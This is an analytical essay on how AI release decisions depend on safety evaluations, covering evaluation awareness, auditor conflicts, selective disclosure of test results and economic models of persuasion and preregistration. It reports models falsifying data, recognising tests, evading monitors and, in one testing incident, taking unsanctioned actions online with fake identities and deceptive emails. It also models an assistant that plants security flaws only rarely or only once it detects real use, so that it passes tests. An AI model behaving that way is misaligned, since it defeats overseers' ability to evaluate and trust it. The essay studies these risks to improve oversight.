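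Astra otherwise did well in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* why responding with more tests can fail. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes deliberately insecure code. After release, the company will use it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would prefer to plant security flaws.

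Suppose first that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw 1% of the time under all conditions. It would almost certainly plant at least one in 1,000 tests, so the odds that an assistant with a clean record is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. More clean tests would lower the odds further.

Now suppose that the assistant acts strategically but can't tell tests from real use. If it plants flaws often, the company will catch it, and if it never plants any, it gains nothing from being released. Its best policy is to plant a flaw about once every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it plants about 10 flaws in real use. If the company doubled the number of tests, the assistant would plant flaws half as often. It would still pass about 37% of the time, but would then plant about 5 flaws in real use.

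The worst case is when an assistant can sometimes tell that it is in real use, for example because it sees news of an event that happened after the tests ended. An assistant that waits for such proof before misbehaving will pass every test, whether there are 1,000 or a million, so the company learns nothing from adding more. If instead tests usually contain clues that they are tests, the assistant may take the absence of clues as a sign of real use and misbehave in a realistic test, so more tests can help.

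(None of this requires the system to be conscious or to want anything. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust, which misled regulators just as effectively.)

In the worked example, an evaluation that every dangerous system passes is slightly worse than useless. It still fails 10% of the safe systems, so a pass raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 5% to 5.5%. If only half of the dangerous systems always pass, the evaluation keeps some value, but repeating it can't bring the share of dangerous systems that pass below 50%.

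Researchers disagree about how much this matters today. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam is more worried, writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Both could be right, since a model can recognise tests without having a long-term plan for exploiting them. Even so, anyone who bases a release decision on good behaviour in tests needs some reason to think that the behaviour will continue outside them.

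### What evaluators can do about it

One response is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had Astra and Sol redo the final step while another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 serious misbehaviour flags and Sol received 73. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, well below Apollo's figures, though the two measurements aren't directly comparable. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

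The simulated records were good but imperfect imitations. A model that had to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. An outside evaluator would need the developer's private usage records to build the same test, so better access would help here too.

Deeper access also lets evaluators compare what a model does with what happens inside it. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a strategic system might learn to defeat these internal checks too, although they think this may be harder than passing a standard test. Using several unrelated methods should help, because the system would have to recognise and pass all of them.

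Monitoring after release can catch what no earlier test could, including a model that waits until real use to misbehave. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's public tool use. But it found that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Monitoring is also little help with open weights, since the developer can't recall them.

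### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers decide which outsiders get early access, what they may examine and when they must finish. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model's capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. A developer can get a favourable report without asking for one by picking the evaluator and giving it only four days.

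Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when AI companies don't pay them. METR, which doesn't take fees from AI companies, disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and experts who have never worked with the developers are hard to find. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between companies and auditors, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

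They propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI.
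- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. They see it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

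A higher level would make it harder for a developer to hide a problem, but the error rates would still be missing. An auditor can verify everything the company says and still use a test that the model recognises as one. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Someone who waited for an evaluation would then know which later updates require another one.

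### Tests that cause harm

Testing can be dangerous, since evaluators often remove a model's safeguards and then ask it to attack something. In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of uninvolved organisations because evaluations were badly contained or misconfigured.

Outside evaluators have made similar mistakes. AISI disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes how the agents created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to a passage from its technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

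This risk is one of the downsides of waiting. In the worked example, a 1% chance that the evaluation causes damage of 200 to other people subtracts 2, as much as another week of delay. The risk also limits how realistic evaluators can make their tests. A model on the live internet has fewer clues that it is in a test, but its attacks can reach real people. AISI's later test of Astra avoided that danger by simulating everything, but the model sometimes noticed the inaccuracies.

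## How do the developer's own disclosed tests change the case for waiting?

A hospital that adopts an outside developer's AI system has to rely on what the developer discloses about its own tests. Good internal results can make an independent evaluation unnecessary, but only if the hospital knows how the developer chose which results to disclose.

In the worked example, the developer estimated a 5% chance of danger after running its own tests. Suppose instead that 5% is the estimate of a separate deployer, which bears all the gains and losses and hasn't yet seen any test results. The developer's tests have the same error rates as the outside evaluator's (20% false passes and 10% false alarms), and each test errs independently of the others.

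### One pass, or the best of three

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system is dangerous, given what its developer disclosed, is the share of dangerous systems among all systems that would lead to the same disclosure. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe.

| What the developer discloses | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance of danger | Value of the outside evaluation |
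|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% | 30.5 |
| Its only test, a pass | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Its only test, a failure | 40 | 95 | 30% | 4.1 |
| One pass, picked from three tests | 24.4 | 949 | 2.5% | 10.3 |

If the system passes a single honest test, the deployer has no reason to wait, because it should release the system whatever the outside evaluator would find. If the system fails, the deployer should release it only if the outside evaluator clears it. Of the 135 systems that fail, the evaluator would clear 85.5 safe ones, for a gain of 8,550, but also 8 dangerous ones, for a loss of 8,000. The net gain of 550 justifies only about two weeks of delay.

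In the last row, a dangerous system has a 51.2% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of failing all three tests, so the developer can show at least one pass for 48.8% of dangerous systems and nearly every safe one. The pass is real, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the only test the developer ran.

A deployer that takes the selected pass at face value thinks the chance of danger is 1.2% and expects to gain 87.3 by releasing at once. It actually gains 72.4 on average, 2.3 less than the 74.7 it would have gained by waiting four weeks for the outside evaluation, even after losing 8 to the delay. If the developer picked its pass from ten tests, the chance of danger is 4.5% and the same mistake reduces the gain by about 18.

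Hidden failures matter even more than these averages suggest. Among the 973 systems that passed at least one of three tests, 45 passed only once, and 19 of those 45 are dangerous. A deployer that could see all three results would release only the systems that passed at least twice. It would gain an average of 87.1 per system across the original 1,000, without any outside evaluation. If it saw only the selected pass, it would gain 72.7 even if it waited. In this example, seeing the developer's full records is worth far more than four weeks of outside testing.

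(Shared blind spots would make the extra results worth much less.)

### When silence is bad news

If the developer discloses nothing, the deployer may still be able to infer how the tests went. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie, but may say nothing or give only a minimum, such as "at least three". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the exact number, even if it is low.

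Sellers with the best products disclose first, which makes the silent ones look worse, so the next best disclose too, until only the worst have a reason to keep quiet. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981) likewise found in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. If everyone knows that a developer ran exactly one test, the developer gains nothing by hiding a failure, because the deployer puts the chance of danger at 30% either way.

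Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran. Suppose half of all developers ran the test, the other half never did, and developers publish only passes. The developers that publish nothing then have 500 untested systems, 25 of them dangerous, and 67.5 systems that failed, 20 of them dangerous, so a system with no published result has a 7.9% chance of being dangerous. Outsiders can't tell a developer whose system failed from one that ran no test, and a deployer with no outside evaluator available would release the failed system. In this case, the outside evaluation is worth 54, more than in any row of the table above.

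We can also infer less from a developer's silence when disclosure is difficult or risky. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain his work on ulcers. He could more quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but nobody could check that. AI developers face a similar problem with technical results, and publishing the details of a biological weapons test might also help somebody build a weapon.

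OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which capabilities need safeguards. In it, the company promises to publish the scope of testing, the capability results and the reasoning behind major deployments, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property. This exception is reasonable, but a deployer who finds a gap in a report can't tell whether OpenAI left out a result because it was bad or because it was sensitive.

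### Designing a test that gets the system released

A developer can publish every test result and still influence the decision through its choice of test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes the limits of this influence using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to question, which forensic tests to order) but must report its full outcome.

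A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them and, in the model, convicts all 60. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still has no better option than to follow it.

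Now take a developer that wants only immediate release. If the outside evaluation costs 8 in delay, the deployer will release at once whenever the chance of danger is at most 2.2%. The developer's best test clears every safe system and as many dangerous ones as that limit allows. Out of 1,000 systems it can clear all 950 safe ones and 21.6 dangerous ones, which is 43% of the dangerous systems. (That three-sevenths is also 43% is a coincidence.)

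The limit depends on how much the deployer would lose by waiting. Let g be the share of dangerous systems that the developer's test clears and c the cost of the delay. For each dangerous system among those that pass, waiting prevents an expected loss of 800 and costs c. For each safe one, it loses 10 through false alarms and costs c as well. The deployer is indifferent when

50g × (800 − c) = 950 × (10 + c)

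which gives g = 19(10 + c) / (800 − c).

| Time the outside evaluation takes | Cost of delay | Dangerous systems the developer's test can clear |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 0 | 24% |
| 1 week | 2 | 29% |
| 4 weeks | 8 | 43% |
| 10 weeks | 20 | 73% |
| 15 weeks | 30 | 99% |

The longer an outside evaluation takes, the weaker the developer's own evidence can be and still persuade the deployer not to wait. If the evaluation takes more than about 15 weeks, the deployer won't wait even if the developer runs no tests. A faster outside evaluation can therefore improve the developer's own tests even if nobody uses it, because the developer has to offer stronger evidence to persuade the deployer to skip it.

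In this model, the deployer gains 73.4 on average with the 43% test, compared with 67.5 if it had no internal test and waited four weeks for the outside evaluation. A perfect internal test would give it 95, so the 43% test misses most of the possible benefit from testing, but it still catches some dangerous systems.

No real developer can tune a test so precisely, but it can easily make one more lenient by giving the AI system fewer attempts, weaker tools or less computing time. The theoretical model also assumes that the deployer knows the test's error rates. Real deployers don't, so a developer might be able to clear even more than 43%.

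An outside test that follows the developer's own may not help much either. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials*, Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck (2021) study trials in which the persuader designs the first test and somebody else, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in some drug trials, fixes which second test follows each result. They show that if one of the two possible follow-up tests is uninformative, the persuader does as well as with no follow-up, because it can design the first test so that the other follow-up happens only when the first test has already revealed the truth.

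An outside evaluator doesn't limit the developer if it examines only the systems that failed the developer's tests and approves the rest. It needs to closely examine systems that passed.

### Extra tests that nobody sees

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer cannot conceal a test result. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) relax this assumption in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. In their model, the developer (the "sender") announces one test and publishes the result, but can then run more tests in private and disclose only the results it likes. The developer knows how many extra tests it can run, but the deployer may not.

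Being able to hide tests does the developer no harm if the deployer knows the maximum number of tests the developer can run. The developer can run that many uninformative tests and publish them all, which proves that it is hiding nothing. It is hard to see how this would work for software tests, because a developer can usually run them again and again.

If the deployer is unsure about the number of tests, the result depends on its options. Suppose it can only release the system or refuse it. If the system passes the developer's best test for persuading the deployer, the developer gets the release it wants. If the system fails, the failure proves that it is dangerous. Extra tests gain the developer nothing in either case, so it can still do as well as if it had promised to run no hidden tests.

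The option of a limited release can give the developer a reason to test in secret. Suppose the deployer refuses a system if the chance that it is safe is below one-third, releases it fully if the chance is above two-thirds, and chooses a limited release in between. The developer values refusal at 0, a limited release at 2 and a full release at 3. If its announced test leaves the chance of safety at one-half, it gets a limited release. It could then secretly run a conclusive test, publish the result if the system is safe, and say nothing if it is dangerous. It would gain a full release in the first case and keep the limited release in the second.

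The deployer can see this temptation, so it has reason to treat silence after the first test as a sign that a second one went badly. Dai and colleagues prove that when a test that is best for persuading the deployer leaves such a temptation, and the deployer is uncertain enough about the number of extra tests, the developer does worse than it would if it could credibly promise to run none.

This suspicion can help the deployer. If there is no upper limit on the number of hidden tests, one possible outcome is that the deployer assumes the worst about anything short of proof, so the developer runs a fully revealing test from the start. But the model also allows less favourable outcomes, without determining which will occur.

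*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) is more optimistic for the developer. In its model, the developer doesn't even announce its first test. It repeats one test as often as it can and shows the best result, and the deployer takes this into account. The developer can still do as well as under full commitment, but each disclosed pass must be evidence that would be stronger if the test had been run only once. In the worked example, the deployer releases at once after a pass on a single run of a test that clears all safe systems and at most 43% of dangerous ones. If everyone knows that the developer runs the test three times and shows one result, that limit falls to 17% for each run.

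The two papers differ partly because Arieli and Stewart's main result allows the deployer to hold any belief after an unexpected disclosure, even one the evidence rules out, while Dai and colleagues require the deployer to accept conclusive proof. The second assumption seems more realistic, since a sensible deployer would hardly refuse a system because the developer had unexpectedly proved it safe.

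### What developers disclose

All these calculations require the deployer to know something about the tests behind a published result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. The companies usually disclosed evaluations but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model trained on a test of safe behaviour, a good score may show only that it learned the answers.

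The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed many indicators and added new companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, so companies can reveal much more than most do.

Reports also include little about how the evaluation was arranged. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on several topics. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. These scores measure what the reports contain, not the quality of the tests. A deployer reading the reports would learn much more about the result than about who had an interest in it.

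The clearest case of developers running several tests and showing only one comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of general ability rather than safety. It ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real leaderboard found that a company could gain from choosing the best score even if the models it submitted were identical.

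A single set of runs can give several results depending on how it is scored, as with METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studies how the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, affects its measured safety. The choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. One exploratory analysis covered 384 combinations of choices. A deployer that asks only how many times the developer ran its test would not learn that the result can depend on such choices.

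Outsiders usually can't rule out that a developer has hidden failed safety tests, though none of this proves that developers do. That doubt weakens a published pass. Suppose the deployer thinks it equally likely that the developer ran one test or ten. A pass then leaves the chance of danger at 2.9%, and the deployer should wait four weeks. The suspicion therefore delays even an honest developer that ran one test, although its result should have made the wait unnecessary.

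### Registering tests and publishing every run

That developer could protect itself by registering its test, which means recording the method and what each result would imply before running it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, a report must at least state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether the developer registered that interpretation of the results, publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party is useful when publishing the test would itself be dangerous.

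Researchers can register tests for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study of *p-hacking*, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tried their methods on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they fixed the full procedure and the rules for which future models would count. They tested six models released after that date, treating the first as confirmation and the other five as exploratory follow-ups. A developer could do the same for its next model, but it could also train that model with the registered test in mind.

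*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers who use registration report longer projects and more stress, though they recommend it overall. In the worked example, an honest pass saves the deployer a four-week wait. Even if registration delayed the release by a week, it would be worthwhile for a developer whose pass would otherwise be distrusted.

The register also has to cover every test. Drug companies must register some trials with the FDA, but can run others after approval without registering them. Even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that results appear. Dai and colleagues cite a finding by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre that only 40.9% of the trials required to report results in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year limit. For AI, someone outside the developer would need to compare the register with the computer logs. Otherwise, the developer could leave a failed run out of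 both the register and the report.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests questions for scientific reviewers that a deployer could also ask. Did the developer specify the model and instructions in advance? How many configurations did it try? Did it plan the checks on its result, or add them afterwards? If the developer can't answer, the deployer should treat the result as preliminary.

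A long report does not replace these answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way to present evaluation results, warns that developers may cite a high score for complete documentation as evidence that the evaluation itself was good. The cards also omit commitments made before a test, so a complete card can describe the one attempt that passed and leave out the others that failed.

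### Checking the test itself

Registering tests and publishing every run would keep a developer from hiding failures, but not from choosing a test that is too easy to pass. The developer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model announces its method and reports whatever it finds, and it still gets 43% of dangerous systems released immediately.

An outside review of the test method could do more. Suppose reviewers make the developer strengthen its test until it clears only 20% of dangerous systems but still clears every safe one. The deployer's average gain would rise from 73.4 to 85, enough to justify more than five weeks of delay. By contrast, waiting four weeks for an outside evaluation after the system passes the original, weaker test would gain nothing, because the developer designed that test to leave the deployer indifferent between releasing and waiting. If the reviewers start while the developer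 is still training the model, the review may not delay the release.

Reviewers need to see the record of test runs as well as the method. If a test has a 20% chance of clearing a dangerous system on each run, and errors are independent between runs, the system has an 89% chance of being cleared at least once in ten runs.

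## What happens when the developer also chooses when to disclose?

Even a developer that must publish every test result can often choose when to run the tests. It might publish everything months before launch, release results one at a time, or publish nothing until launch day. A deployer then has to guess both what the developer will disclose next and what an outside evaluator will find.

Economists study this problem in models where one party controls some of the information and another decides when to act. The answers depend heavily on *commitment*, the ability to bind yourself in advance to a policy you may later want to break. A developer that promises in March to publish its full results in June is committed only if something would stop it from breaking that promise in May.

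### Promising a full report later

*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a decision-maker who chooses when to take one irreversible step, such as launching a product. The step's value depends on a public factor that changes over time, such as market size, and on a hidden quality that is high or low. A second party can test the quality at any time and in any amount of detail. It can't hide the results, and it initially knows no more about the quality than the decision-maker. But it wants the step to happen later, or sooner, than the decision-maker would like.

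For an AI release, the deployer is the decision-maker. The party that wants delay could be an outside evaluator that is more cautious than the deployer. (The paper's main example is a drug company that wants a regulator to put off a recall.)

In the worked example, with a 5% chance of danger, releasing now is worth 45 to the deployer. If the evaluator can tell for certain which systems are dangerous, and commits to publishing everything on a fixed date and nothing before then, waiting is worth 95 minus 2 for each week. The deployer will therefore wait for up to 25 weeks. Orlov and colleagues prove that a party that favours delay does best by making this kind of promise, with full disclosure coming about as late as the decision-maker will tolerate. In their model, the report comes when the public value reaches a certain level rather than on a calendar date.

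An evaluator that can't commit to a reporting date could postpone its report again in week 25, because it would still prefer more delay. A deployer that expects this won't wait for the report. The evaluator can then only disclose just enough to stop each release when it is about to happen. Out of 1,000 systems, it could certify 450 as safe and leave the other 550 unresolved, including all 50 dangerous ones. Each unresolved system would then have a 9.1% chance of being dangerous, which is just high enough for the deployer to hold it back. The evaluator would stop 550 releases, but the deployer would still gain 45 on average, the same as if it had released all 1,000 immediately.

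Orlov and colleagues call this gradual release of information *pipetting* and suggest that a long run of inconclusive tests may be a warning sign. The evaluator can still credibly promise a late but full report without commitment if it and the deployer want nearly the same thing, because it then reaches a point where it, too, wants the deployer to know the truth.

A party that lacks commitment can also get it by having somebody else run its future tests. Drug companies often hire contract research organisations to run trials, and the model predicts that these trials are more informative on average than in-house ones but come much later.

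### Why an eager developer may have to show everything

A developer in a hurry to launch has the opposite bias and wants the deployer to release as soon as possible. In the model, the developer's freedom to run more tests can work against it.

The developer's best test in the last section, which cleared 43% of the dangerous systems, brought the chance of danger down to 2.2%, just low enough for immediate release. But the developer could run another test tomorrow. If the deployer expected that test to show for certain whether the system was dangerous, it would lose about 0.3 by waiting a day and avoid an expected loss of 22. The 43% test therefore leads to immediate release only if the deployer believes that the developer has nothing more to disclose.

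In the model, the deployer has good reason to expect more disclosure. The public value of the release keeps changing, and if it fell tomorrow, today's evidence would no longer be enough. The developer would then want to disclose more to save the release. The deployer anticipates this, so it waits for more evidence. Its waiting gives the developer a reason to disclose sooner, which makes waiting even more attractive. The developer therefore ends up disclosing everything immediately.

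Orlov and colleagues prove that immediate full disclosure is always a possible outcome. It is essentially the only one if release is so unattractive at first that the deployer wouldn't go ahead even with a system it knew to be good.

The developer can end up worse off than if it had no way to test. At a 5% chance of danger, a deployer that expects no test results from anyone releases all 1,000 systems. A deployer that successfully holds out for conclusive results releases only the 950 safe ones, so the developer loses 50 releases because it is able to test. In a special case that Orlov and colleagues solve, a developer that could commit would run one partly informative test at the start and then stay quiet, much like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

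This does resemble a developer eager to release, which wants a quick decision, keeps building new tests, and can't easily promise to stop running them. A large customer could take advantage of this by refusing to adopt the system until the developer shares the remaining results.

This result doesn't justify expecting full disclosure from AI companies, though. It holds only if the developer can't hide what it finds and the next disclosure is only an instant away, so that the deployer loses nothing by holding out for more. Real tests take days or weeks, and the deployer loses something with each week of waiting. A developer that releases its own system also has no separate deployer to persuade, unless a regulator or a large customer can hold out for more disclosure.

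Developers also tend to know a lot about a system before they formally test it. Orlov and colleagues argue informally that the same outcomes remain possible even if the developer already knows the system's quality, as long as the deployer draws conclusions only from the results and not from the developer's choice of test.

When testing takes time and resources from both sides, theory predicts much less. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, study a sender who builds up evidence gradually and a receiver who can stop listening at any moment. Neither can commit in advance. If the receiver expects little evidence, it decides immediately, so the sender has to gamble on persuading it in one go, which confirms the low expectation. If the receiver expects a lot, the sender has a reason to keep going, because stopping would only make the receiver wait for it to resume.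 When the process requires very little time and resources, the possible outcomes range from no persuasion, through the sender's best result, to full disclosure. A deployer's expectations about a developer could therefore matter as much as the developer's incentives.

### A deadline and an outside report

So far, only the biased party has produced evidence about the system's quality. *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) adds outside results that the persuader doesn't control and a deadline for the other side's decision. Both sides see every result and prefer earlier payoffs, and neither can commit to its future actions.

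Suppose a hospital must decide within two months whether to adopt an AI system. A safe system is worth 2 to the hospital, a dangerous one is worth 0, and keeping its current software is worth 1. Each payoff is worth 10% less if it comes in the second month. (This model shrinks all payoffs with delay instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so the numbers here are specific to it.) The hospital initially thinks that only 300 of 1,000 such systems are safe. Between the two months, an outside evaluator will report. It catches half of the dangerous systems and never fails a safe one.

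In the second month, the hospital has no more reports to wait for, so it adopts any system with at least a 50% chance of being safe. In the first month, it can wait for the report, so it adopts immediately only if that chance is at least 69%.

The developer can design whatever test it likes in either month, and it cares only about adoption. If it wants a decision in the first month, its best test clears all 300 safe systems and 133 dangerous ones, which brings a cleared system's chance of being safe to 69%. The hospital adopts these 433 systems and rejects the rest.

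The developer can instead disclose just enough to make the hospital willing to wait for the report. The hospital will wait if a system has at least a 41% chance of being safe, so the developer can use a weaker test that clears the 300 safe systems and 436 dangerous ones. The evaluator then catches 218 of the dangerous ones. The hospital adopts all 518 remaining systems, each of which has a 58% chance of being safe.

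| Developer's plan | Systems adopted | Dangerous systems adopted | Value to the developer | Average value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade the hospital in the first month | 433 | 133 | 433 | 1.17 |
| Keep it uncertain until the second month | 518 | 218 | 466 | 1.00 |

The developer prefers to wait, even after losing 10% to the delay. The hospital does no better than if it had always kept its current software, and it adopts more dangerous systems despite waiting for an independent evaluation. The evaluation report is useful, but the developer discloses less because it expects the report.

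A more accurate evaluator can leave the hospital worse off. If the evaluator caught only 30% of the dangerous systems, the developer would do better to persuade the hospital in the first month, and the hospital's average would be 1.08. With an evaluator that catches 50%, the average falls to 1.00.

A later deadline can help the hospital by leading it to decide sooner. Suppose the hospital has a third month, and a second report that catches half of the remaining dangerous systems arrives before then. Two reports would catch more systems than the developer wants, and a system that passed both would look safer than it needed to for the developer to persuade the hospital. Keeping the hospital uncertain is now worth at most 403 to the developer, less than the 433 from persuading it in the first month. The hospital therefore decides immediately and gets 1.17 again.

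Bizzotto and colleagues show that the developer holds back in this way only under fairly narrow conditions. Both sides must be patient, the outside report must be neither very weak nor very strong, and the deadline must be close. If the outside results could prove a system safe but never prove it dangerous, or if there were no deadline, the developer would always persuade the hospital in the first period.

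A fixed launch date or the end of a purchasing round could serve as the deadline, and deployers sometimes know when an outside report is due. The assumption that a failed evaluation proves danger is less realistic, since evaluators also raise false alarms. Many deployers can also postpone their own deadlines, and the hospital in the example would gain by doing so. Still, a developer may disclose little before an outside report because it expects its audience to be easier to persuade afterwards, rather than because it is hiding a failure.

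### Who decides when there is enough evidence

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a developer who pays for research that gradually reveals whether a product is good. Everyone sees the results. The developer gains from approval even if the product is bad, while the approver, who could be a deployer or a regulator, gains only if it is good. The developer can give up at any time, and approval is irreversible.

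Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

- **One request.** The developer decides when to stop testing and asks for approval once. The approver can only accept or refuse.
- **Open-ended demands.** The approver can keep asking for more evidence, and nobody can promise to stop.
- **An announced standard.** The approver commits at the start to approve once the evidence reaches a certain level.

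The history of American drug regulation offers a comparison. In the early twentieth century, companies could bring drugs to market more or less when they liked, and doctors and patients decided whether to use them. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required safety data before a drug could be marketed, and the FDA gradually gained the power to demand more. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, the 1962 amendments let the agency set standards before the research started.

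With one request, the developer stops testing as soon as the approver is barely willing to accept, so the approver gains nothing on average from the approval. In the worked example, this happens at a 9.1% chance of danger. Open-ended demands produce the strictest standard, because the approver gets more evidence without paying for it. But they also make the developer give up sooner after bad early results, even on some safe systems.

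An announced standard lies between the two and leaves both sides at least as well off as open-ended demands for evidence. The approver commits to accepting somewhat less evidence than it will later want, and the developer responds by testing doubtful products for longer. The commitment matters because the approver will be tempted to ask for another test once the developer meets the standard.

If research were free and delay did no harm, an announced standard would also be best for the two sides combined, since the approver could wait until the research revealed the whole truth. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, the single request can be better. With a single request, the developer controls only when the testing ends, and the approver can still refuse. The developer also knows no more than the approver in this model, so the single request does not leave the decision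 to the informed party, as people sometimes say it does.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose 150 of 1,000 systems are dangerous. As before, the approver gains 100 from approving a safe system and loses 1,000 from approving a dangerous one, so it would refuse an untested system. The developer earns 200 from any approval. A quick test clears all the safe systems and 85 dangerous ones, and costs the developer 10 per system. A thorough test clears all the safe systems and only 40 dangerous ones, but costs 70 per system.

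The developer would choose the quick test, which gives it 177 on average and leaves the approver with 0. An approver that could set the standard would require the thorough test, which gives the approver 45 and the developer 108. This choice lowers their combined total from 177 to 153 because the approver ignores the developer's costs. If the thorough test cost less than 46, the approver's choice would give the higher total.

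That total leaves out losses to everyone else. If each dangerous release also caused outsiders a loss of 1,000, the quick test would be worth 92 and the thorough one 113, which reverses the ranking. This omission seems serious for AI systems that could help criminals attack third parties. The result is a better argument for making tests cheaper and faster, or for sharing their cost, than for letting developers decide when they have tested enough.

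### Publishing everything, then stopping

Even a developer that hides nothing benefits from choosing when to stop testing. Suppose it publishes each test result as it comes in and stops as soon as the chance of danger has fallen from 5% to 2.2%. If tests are cheap and it can continue indefinitely, nearly every safe system will eventually reach that level, and so will about 43% of the dangerous ones, the same share as with the carefully designed test. Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that, for a single request, a developer that controls only when to stop does as well as one that can design any test, as the costs of research and delay approach zero.

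Wald's tester bears the loss from both kinds of error, but a developer that only wants a release has no reason to continue testing once the deployer is satisfied.

Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, ask whether a developer that chooses when to disclose would gain by blurring its results, for example by adding noise, reporting only broad categories or delaying publication. In their model, evidence arrives continuously, the deployer releases the system if the chance that it is safe is above a threshold, and delay hurts the developer more and more as time passes. The developer commits to a disclosure policy at the start. Under these conditions, it can do no better than to publish everything as it arrives and choose when to stop. Blurring can leave the deployer with the same final beliefs, but it takes at least as long on average and can make the timing riskier.

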